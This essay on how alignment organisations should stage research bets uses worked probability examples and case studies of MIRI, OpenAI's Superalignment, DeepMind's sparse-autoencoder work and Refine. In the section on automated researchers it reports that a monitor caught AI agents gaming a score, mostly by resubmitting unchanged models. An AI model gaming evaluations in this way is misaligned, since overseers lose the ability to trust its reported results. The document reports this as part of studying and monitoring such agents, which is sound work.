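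There may still be time for useful work after AI researchers arrive. If they could finish an abandoned direction in a few months, choosing the wrong direction now would do much less harm. But this depends on people being able to tell whether the AI researchers' work is correct, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for work that would soon help people check research done by AI, and weaken the case for a three-year project with no intermediate results.

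People who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. The expert panel also predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

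However, underestimating progress over the next 18 months doesn't prove that a forecast for 2050 is wrong. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, concludes that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable and that they neither establish nor rule out an early arrival of AGI.

The forecasts also change quickly. Hassabis's forecast was five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 by October. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. (An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human software staff.) An organisation that makes a three-year commitment should expect its estimate of the deadline to move by a year or more before the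 work is finished, so it needs a way to reconsider.

### Trials before a large bet

Staged commitment means giving several directions a small trial and then putting most of the effort into the one that looks best. Before it starts, the organisation sets a stopping rule that defines when it will end or shrink that work.

Suppose an organisation has 100 units of effort and ten research directions to choose from. One of them will succeed if it gets 60 units, the other nine will fail however much they get, and the organisation can't tell them apart. If it commits to one at random, it succeeds 10 per cent of the time.

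It could instead spend 4 units on a trial of each direction, which leaves 60 for the main bet. Suppose the trial flags the good direction with probability h and each bad direction with probability q, all independently. The organisation picks at random among the flagged directions, or among all ten if the trials flag none. Its chance of success is

h × (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰)/(10q) + (1 − h) × (1 − q)⁹/10.

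The first term covers cases where the trial flags the good direction and the organisation picks it over any bad ones also flagged. The second covers a lucky guess when the trials flag nothing.

| Chance of flagging the good direction | Chance of flagging each bad one | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | No trials | 10% |
| 70% | 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 10% | 22% |
| 70% | 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

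Trials that flag the good direction 70 per cent of the time, and each bad one 10 per cent of the time, raise the chance of success almost fivefold, to 47 per cent. If they flag each bad direction 30 per cent of the time instead, the chance of success falls by about half, because there are nine bad directions to confuse with the good one. Even at the lower error rate, a flagged direction that the organisation picks is the good one only 52 per cent of the time. A successful trial can therefore justify a larger bet, but it is poor evidence that the method works, and a developer should not also use it as proof of safety.

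The trials cost the organisation very little in this example, because the 40 units it would have left after committing blind are too few to fund a second direction. If a direction needed 70 units, testing all ten would leave too little for the main bet, and the organisation would always fail. Testing seven would leave 72 units. If it then picked a flagged direction, or one of the three untested ones if none was flagged, it would succeed about 41 per cent of the time. A small organisation may therefore do best to test only some of the candidates.

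Trials also take time, but the delay is often worth it. Suppose the trials take six months, the bet then takes three years, and there is a 50 per cent chance each year that useful time runs out. If the organisation commits without trials, its probability of succeeding in time is 0.10 × 0.5³, or about 1.3 per cent. If it runs the better trials first, the probability is 0.47 × 0.5³·⁵, or about 4.1 per cent. With a known deadline in exactly three years, though, it would have to commit at once or choose a shorter bet.

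### Setting a stopping rule

A stopping rule is most valuable when stopping early leaves an organisation enough resources for another attempt. Suppose the organisation above has 130 units, so that 90 remain after the trials. Without a stopping rule, it spends 60 on its chosen direction and has too little left to try another, so its chance of success is still 47 per cent. If a review after 30 units reliably identifies a bad direction, the organisation can stop there and spend the remaining 60 on its second choice, which raises its chance of success to 68 per cent.

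Reviews will sometimes end good work, but an imperfect review can still be much better than none. If this review wrongly stopped the good direction one time in five, the chance of success would be 58 per cent. That chance would fall below the original 47 per cent only if the review stopped the good direction more than about 45 per cent of the time. With only 100 units, stopping halfway would leave 30, too few for a second attempt, although the organisation could still release those people to work elsewhere.

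A usable rule specifies a measurement, a threshold, a date and a consequence. For example, an organisation working on debate might decide to cut the team from 30 people to five if, after nine months, judges who watch a debate answer questions no more accurately than judges who hear from a single AI adviser. Setting the rule at the start matters because, by the review, staff will have careers invested in the direction and can nearly always think of one more experiment.

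The measurement also has to be precise enough. Suppose judges are right 70 per cent of the time with a single adviser and would be right 75 per cent of the time with debate. An 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires about 1,250 questions for each method. With 100 questions for each, the chance is only about one in eight. A rule that ended the work whenever such a small test showed no significant result would usually end it even if debate helped this much.

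Events outside the project can trigger a rule too. An organisation might review its bet if another group solves the same problem, if a shared assumption turns out to be false, or if it comes to expect the deadline before the work can be finished.

### When small trials mislead

Staging fails when a trial is below a direction's minimum scale. If debate needs five people to produce anything useful, a team of two will fail whether or not debate is a good direction. The trial then flags good and bad directions equally often, as in the last row of the table, and the organisation has spent 40 units only to end up back at a 10 per cent chance.

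Slow feedback causes a different problem. Suppose five of the ten directions show results quickly, and trials are 70 per cent likely to flag the good one if it is among them. The other five take years to show anything, so trials never flag them. The organisation picks a flagged direction if it has one and otherwise picks a slow one at random. It then picks the good direction 57 per cent of the time if that direction is quick, but only 12 per cent of the time if it is slow. In the slow case, the organisation has a 41 per cent chance of picking a quick direction that looked good by chance, and otherwise it has to guess among the five slow ones.

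Staged commitment favours directions that show results early, even if slower ones are more valuable. An organisation can partly correct for this by comparing quick directions only with other quick ones and setting aside some effort for slow ones. A slow direction still needs a stopping rule, but the rule could depend on whether it reaches an intermediate step, such as proving a particular theorem or correctly predicting how a small model will behave.

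### Whether automated research makes trials cheap

If AI agents can run trials, an organisation might test many more directions before committing its staff. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on ten problems that already had public benchmarks. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests so that a model will comply.

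For each problem, four agents surveyed the literature. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent the model to a separate evaluator. The agents could read one another's results before trying again. They weren't allowed to train the small model on the benchmarks' questions or have it imitate a stronger model.

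The evaluator measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. A method that raised the score from 40 to 70 per cent, for example, closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

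The agents found useful methods for all ten problems. Their top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These gains mostly held when another AI system questioned the models over several turns. Optimising for only one benchmark did not produce a result that generalised.

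The trials were also cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the compute for training. The agents typically produced around 150 scored methods for each problem.

The comparison with people is weaker evidence. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven of the ten problems these ideas covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, so the optimizer's curse inflates it. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

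A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Human organisations should watch for this too, because they do much the same if they repeat a trial until their favourite direction passes.

These agents mostly tested variants of one approach to each problem. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power-seeking, 95 per cent trained it on preferences between answers. Giving them a human idea to start from didn't improve the results, although they were free to abandon the idea after trying it. This is good evidence that agents can search within a direction, but it isn't good evidence that they can compare very different directions.

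*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a harder task, which was to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data has changed. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

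The agents did all the engineering, including repairing computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, but both papers were clearly below the standard for publication, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents rejected them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never returned to them, although it had 110 hours left. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

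One of the questions gave much the same result with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software, but two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Chen and colleagues may be biased the other way, because two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme and they tested Anthropic's models.

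The two studies are compatible because agents in the first had a score to improve, while agents in the second had to decide what would count as good evidence. Trials of whole alignment directions involve both kinds of work. Agents can make the experiments much cheaper, but if they reject directions after weak tests, the trials will miss good ones more often.

Suppose automated trials cost 1 unit each instead of 4, but flag the good direction only 30 per cent of the time. For the same 40 units, the organisation can run four trials of every direction and pick the one with the most flags. If the errors are independent, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent from one careful trial of each direction. Matching that would take about seven cheap trials per direction. If the agents all make the same error in every trial, the chance of success stays at 22 per cent however many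 trials they run. Copies of one model could easily share an error in this way, so people should design at least some of the trials or check why the agents rejected a direction.

### Which directions offer quick tests

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* covers some problems that researchers can measure within days and others they can barely define. The table gives example tests for some of these problems and what each test does not settle.

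| Work | Possible quick test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | How often known attacks obtain a useful harmful answer | Whether attackers will find new methods |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | The strong model's accuracy on questions with known answers | Whether it works when nobody knows the answers |
| Monitoring a model's internal activity | Whether a detector distinguishes secure code from insecure code | Whether it recognises harmful code that the model writes on its own initiative |
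| Judging a capable model's alignment | No agreed test | Whether a model that behaves well in the laboratory will do so elsewhere |

Most alignment directions have both testable and untestable parts. For example, researchers can't easily measure whether scalable oversight ultimately works, because people can't check the work themselves. But they can build an artificial version of the problem in which they know the correct answers and give the supervisor flawed ones. Anthropic recommends creating such tests. Within months, these tests can show that an oversight method fails on an easy case, which is enough to trigger a stopping rule. But a method that passes may still fail on a system more capable than its designers.

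Bowkis and colleagues suggest two further ways to test work that is hard to judge. Researchers can use tasks that experts find easy to check and non-experts find hard, then measure how much a method such as debate helps the non-experts. They can also use completed research that is too recent to be in a model's training data, which gives them a known answer to check the model's work against. Both would give quicker feedback on some of the slow directions, but only for questions that people have been able to answer.

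Other failures may be slow to test no matter what researchers do. Chen and colleagues point out that some may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days, so observing them reliably could take many long runs. They propose training models to predict which methods will work, so that researchers can reserve the long runs for the most promising methods. Researchers would need to check those predictions against completed runs, which are scarce because they take so long.

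Choosing between directions is even harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues include allocating resources between research directions among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An agent trained to make recommendations that people approve of could therefore learn to recommend persuasive directions instead of good ones. An organisation that uses agents to choose its main bet should ask them to predict the results of specific experiments, and run some of those experiments before it commits its staff.

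## What concentrated and spread bets in alignment have produced

MIRI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each assigned a team to one approach to alignment and later reduced or ended the work. Refine, a research incubator, instead set out to create new directions. Much of the evidence about these bets comes from the people who made them, so it reveals more about their reasons than about what a different choice would have achieved.

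### MIRI's search for new foundations

From 2013, MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, a mathematical study of how a reasoning system can understand a larger world that contains it. In 2017 it started a second programme, which MIRI (2017) described as a step towards exploring several research programmes at once. But the new programme soon became its largest focus, so the plan to diversify led to a concentrated bet instead.

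Developers build modern AI systems with gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network step by step to improve its outputs. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that the institute thought an AGI built this way would be too opaque to align. MIRI wanted a new basis for building AI, as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. Its researchers also wrote software to test their ideas on alignment problems they considered deeper than any previously studied on a computer.

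In the update, MIRI wrote that it had previously known how to speed up its research only by adding an unusual kind of mathematician, but now believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute. It also expected the central task, stating the alignment problem precisely, to be partly serial, because some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported three more research staff than at its 2017 fundraiser and expected six to eight hires by the end of 2019.

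MIRI acknowledged that people had to judge the programme's progress at that stage mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations, and guessed that most outsiders would find it of no practical interest. Its staff relied on their own sense of which small achievements pointed to larger ones. They were still confident, and MIRI wrote in the update that "none of us expect this research to die soon."

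MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private by default. It worried that some insights could help others build more capable AI, and its researchers reported that they thought more freely in closed sessions. It expected the policy to speed up its research on the whole, but listed several drawbacks. For example, outside scientists would give it less useful criticism, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.

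Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not say whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Slow progress was part of the reason, because Soares argued that alignment researchers work under a deadline and should drop work that is going too slowly for something that might be ready in time. He did not mention any threshold, set in advance, that the programme had missed.

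During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved to quieter areas and lived together, which may have affected when MIRI left its 2017 programme. MIRI reported that the researchers got feedback faster, ran more experiments on decisive questions and changed course more often, and that leaving the programme was the biggest change of course. If the move hastened that decision, a scheduled review might have prompted it even earlier.

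MIRI (2024) reports yearly expenses of between $5.4 million and $7.7 million for 2019 to 2023, with the peak in 2020. It therefore spent between $13.1 million and $15.4 million on all its activities in 2019 and 2020 combined. The programme used only part of that money, but it had been running since 2017, so the two-year total leaves out its earlier spending.

MIRI's research push left very little that other people can use. In a discussion of the fundraiser MIRI (2025) held, an employee said that, in their personal view, the push had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. (The employee dates it to 2020 and 2021, when MIRI was already scaling back, but seems to mean the same programme.) The two judgements are compatible, since a good bet can fail. But because most of the work stayed private, outsiders can't check whether the odds justified the bet, and another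 group that wanted to replace gradient descent would not know which ideas MIRI had already ruled out.

MIRI's smaller programmes have produced more public results than its main one, but the comparison is unfair because most of the main programme's results were secret. Two of the smaller programmes produced what MIRI considered its most interesting public work of 2020. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning for cases in which none of the reasoner's hypotheses is exactly right. The smaller programmes also gave MIRI work to continue when its main bet failed. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022.

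MIRI made a larger change in its 2024 strategy, which ranked policy and public communication above research. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it expected. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it had become relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt the most advanced AI development for a long time.

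The failed bet only partly explains this change, because MIRI was also pessimistic about most other groups' proposals. In 2020 it had considered housing a more diverse set of projects instead. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed with the new strategy because she thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The field also lost much of what Krakovna had valued in MIRI in 2017, which was its work on assumptions that no one else was exploring.

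### Superalignment and the promised compute

OpenAI announced its bet in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). Methods such as RLHF depend on people judging a model's answers, and people could not reliably judge systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within the decade and set itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning them.

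The plan was to build an AI system roughly as good as a person at alignment research, then use a lot of computing power to do much more of that research. To make the first system trustworthy, the team would use other AI systems to help supervise its training, and search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests detected them.

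Superalignment was one bet on automating alignment research, pursued through several methods. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and promised it, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) cites a post by Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, saying that most of the previous alignment team joined it.

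OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after about ten months. Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had just left, and the company moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to the promised share. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra computing power. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of the six said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

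Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested OpenAI shares, or both. OpenAI did not respond to the request for comment, but Leike had said publicly that the team sometimes struggled to get computing power. The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, while one said it had existed from the beginning.

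The promise was too vague to enforce. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total had since quadrupled, the promised fifth would have been only 5 per cent of the new total.

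The team's methods had different technical weaknesses, but they all drew on one budget. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member with enough influence inside the company to defend that budget successfully. When he stopped working there, every method lost that protection at once. An organisation can therefore spread its effort over several research directions and still have them all fail together because they share a funder.

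Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and outlined a different approach, with more testing of the models the company was developing and less theoretical work on future ones. So the dispute was about which research was worth doing as well as how much support it should get. The bet ended before anyone could tell whether the plan would work. Part of the plan has since continued elsewhere, for example in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's 2026 trials of automated alignment researchers.

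### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on another model's internal activity. It rewrites that activity as a combination of a few components from a very large set. Researchers hope that each component matches a concept people can understand, so that the full set could serve as a dictionary for reading the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team invested heavily in the method. Posts by team member Kramár and colleagues include two improved designs and early access to SAEs for Gemma 2, an openly available Google model.

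*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls SAEs the hot topic of the previous year and a half in research on how models work internally. But most studies had measured only how well SAEs reproduced a model's original activity, or how much the model's predictions worsened when the reproduction replaced it. Few had rigorously tested whether SAEs did anything useful better than simpler methods.

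In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team published such a check. They tested how well SAEs detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data, and compared them with linear probes, which add up a model's internal signals using weights learned from labelled examples. The probes are simple and need little compute, and they did better than the SAEs. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research "for the moment".

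Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar results on other tasks. SAEs at first looked promising for finding misleading patterns in data and for detecting poor-quality data sets, but simple methods did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers had wanted SAEs to do better, but that each encouraging result disappeared once they looked hard enough for a good alternative to compare it with. Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

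*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* helps explain why earlier measurements had looked better. It tests four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known components. Three found only 7 to 9 per cent of those components, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reproduce a model's activity fairly well without finding the components that produced it.

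Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had stopped hoping to reverse-engineer models completely by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him. In December the team announced a general change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would work directly on problems that matter for making AGI safe and measure its progress on proxy tasks, smaller tasks that stand in for the real problem. It urged other researchers who shared its goals to do the same.

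Under the new approach, researchers on individual projects should set a time limit on open-ended exploration and then test what they have learned on a proxy task. They should also try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model directly or using a probe, and design new methods only if those fail. The first rule is close to a stopping rule. Comparing SAEs with linear probes earlier would have fit the second rule and might have saved several groups a year of work.

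The team could stop working on SAEs without losing its staff or most of their skills, since people who know how to study a model's internal activity can also build probes. SAEs remain available to anyone who finds a better use for them. The team mainly lost research time and whatever else it could have achieved in that time.

### The case for ambitious interpretability

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results apply only to certain uses of SAEs, which may be poor at acting on known concepts but are especially good at finding unknown ones. A linear probe for harmful intent needs examples labelled as harmful, so it can't reveal a danger nobody has thought of. If this argument is right, the DeepMind test was fair for detecting known harms but didn't test what SAEs do best.

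A second objection is to the demand for quick and measurable benefits. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. This is a good reason not to require every research direction to explain its eventual benefits. But if nobody can recognise breakthroughs in advance, nobody can know that ambitious interpretability is one of them. The argument supports keeping some people on it more than making a large bet on it.

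Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that when researchers compare interpretability methods with easier methods that ignore a model's internals, they select for work that scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This bias is worth watching for, but it did not decide the SAE comparison, because linear probes read a model's internals too.

The pragmatic approach also assumes that its methods will transfer to models very different from today's. They may not, because the testable tasks Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* use today's models. The field is less exposed to this risk than the DeepMind team is, because many more people work on sparse coding and reverse engineering than on pragmatic interpretability, according to Arb Research's staff estimates. The field would lose that protection if most of those people followed the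 team's advice.

### Reinforcement learning as an unplanned bet

According to Hendrycks and Woodside, early AI safety research concentrated on reinforcement learning because a few of the first safety researchers considered it the most promising route to AGI. No organisation made that decision. People who wanted to study deep learning then faced the argument that they should use reinforcement-learning environments anyway, because reinforcement learning was "strictly more general".

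The argument is true in a narrow sense. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples with known answers, and a researcher can always restate such a task as earning a reward for the right answer. But restating a problem doesn't make it easier to solve, and Hendrycks and Woodside considered the problems specific to reinforcement learning much less tractable. Meanwhile, most machine-learning researchers outside safety were concentrating on deep learning.

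Hendrycks and Woodside give no figures for how many people were involved. The work was not wasted, since RLHF applies reinforcement learning to large language models, and by 2023 OpenAI was citing it as an example of current alignment methods. But the bet meant that research on the safety of deep learning in general started later and with fewer people than it could have. No one could have stopped the bet, because it consisted of many separate decisions by people who shared a view of the future.

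### Refine's attempt at breadth

Conjecture, a company working on alignment, ran a programme called Refine from August to October 2022. Refine paid five people to develop their own ideas, whereas most programmes for new alignment researchers place them with established ones, whose assumptions they tend to adopt. The participants spent two weeks on the philosophy of science and the nature of the alignment problem, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback on them and writing them up.

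In *What I Learned Running Refine*, the programme's founder scored it 0 out of 5 on its goal of producing researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were fairly close to established approaches. A third was still developing an idea. A fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

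The founder blamed the way Refine was run. It had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities with a strong interest in AI risk, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and linguists or sociologists were unlikely to apply. In the founder's view, the selection process should have given more weight to whether applicants could generate ideas and cope with working alone. The programme should also have begun with a survey of existing research and a search for flaws in people's models of alignment.

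The recruitment problem would affect any funder who wants variety. Five people who read the same websites are likely to share assumptions, so paying them to work separately does not produce five independent directions.

The participants still benefited. They published about 25 posts, and every participant said they would highly recommend the programme. Several established researchers judged that the participants had a deep understanding of alignment by the end, although some participants had worked in the field before.

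A result of 0 out of 5 is also very weak evidence about the idea behind the incubator. If each participant had a 10 per cent chance of producing a radically new agenda, all five would fail 59 per cent of the time. Even if each had a 45 per cent chance, all five would fail about one time in 20. A radically new agenda may also take more than three months to develop, in which case the programme was below its minimum scale.

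The founder decided against a second cohort because doing it properly would take more effort and other programmes were expanding, especially SERI MATS, which matches each newcomer with a mentor. The founder had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, since it leaves the question of how to solve alignment to someone else. The founder had a neglected approach to that question and preferred to work on it.

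The founder stopped funding a broad range of work to concentrate on one direction. That may well have been the better use of one person's time, but it left a gap in the field. In reply to a comment, the founder agreed that SERI MATS would probably not reach people from very different backgrounds, though another fellowship, PIBBSS, might.

### Comparing the five cases

| Bet | Could its promise be tested early? | Effect on other directions | Cost of the error | Stopping rule |
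|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's new foundations | Mostly by the staff's own judgement | Small, since few groups shared its assumptions | Almost four years of its main effort | None stated |
| Superalignment | In part, with experiments on existing models | All the team's methods lost support together | Ten months, and the disruption of OpenAI's main alignment team | A four-year goal, but no stated rule |
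| SAEs at Google DeepMind | Yes, by comparison with linear probes | Weakened the case for SAE work elsewhere | Research time | None stated beforehand; time limits on exploration since |
| Early focus on reinforcement learning | Not by any single test | Left other deep-learning safety research short of people | A later start on that research | None, as nobody controlled the bet |
| Refine | In part, within three months | None apparent | Three months' support for five people, and the founder's time | A clear target, tried first on one cohort |

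The SAE work is the clearest case of an idea failing a test, though the failure concerns particular uses of SAEs. Superalignment failed mainly for lack of support. Refine's founder described poor execution and a change of mind about the goal. The reinforcement-learning direction produced something valuable but attracted too large a share of the field. MIRI's own leaders could not tell whether the idea or the execution was at fault.

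The cause of a failure determines how much other people should learn from it. Suppose a direction has a 30 per cent chance of being sound. A sound direction succeeds within the period of the bet 50 per cent of the time with proper support and 5 per cent of the time without it. An unsound one never succeeds. If the direction fails despite proper support, the chance that it is sound falls to 18 per cent. If it fails without that support, the chance is still 29 per cent, so a funder has almost as much reason to back it as before.

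If the funder thinks the support was equally likely to have been adequate or inadequate, the chance is 24 per cent. Outsiders are in roughly this position with MIRI's programme. A detailed record of what its researchers tried could raise or lower the figure, and outsiders' lack of that evidence is one of the drawbacks of keeping failed work private.

### What so few cases can establish

Four of the five cases are concentrated bets, and none of the four delivered what its backers first hoped for. That doesn't show that concentration is the worse policy, since these cases are well known partly because people wrote about what went wrong. A bet that succeeds may become a standard method without anyone writing such an account.

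Heavy tails make a small sample even less informative. Suppose a concentrated bet has a 10 per cent chance of yielding 100 units and otherwise yields nothing, while spreading the same effort always yields 5. Concentration is then twice as good on average, but four concentrated bets would all fail 66 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 10 per cent success rate from a 5 per cent one would require over 400 independent bets at each rate. The shallow review found only about 70 agendas in the whole field.

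The bets also differed in many ways besides concentration. MIRI was a nonprofit looking for an alternative to machine learning, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team worked inside a company that was competing to build the systems the team studied. Some bets are also hard to classify as concentrated or spread, since MIRI's began as diversification and Superalignment included several methods. Nobody knows what the same people would have achieved if they had concentrated their work more or less.

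A single case can still disprove a general claim. The DeepMind results show that researchers can learn something about an ambitious direction before it is complete, because a comparison with a simple method was enough to change one team's plans. MIRI's programme shows that experienced researchers can be confident in a direction and lose hope in it two years later. Superalignment shows that a public promise of resources may last less than a quarter of the time a plan needs. An organisation considering a large bet could check its own plans against these cases by asking what simple method it has to beat, what would change its mind within two years, and who could withdraw its funding.

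The MIRI employee who called the 2017 programme the right bet also said that MIRI seems to be well calibrated when it estimates a project's chance of success. Future cases would be more informative if organisations published such estimates when they started projects, along with what they would count as success. Others could then compare the forecasts with the results and begin to measure how much foresight people in the field have.
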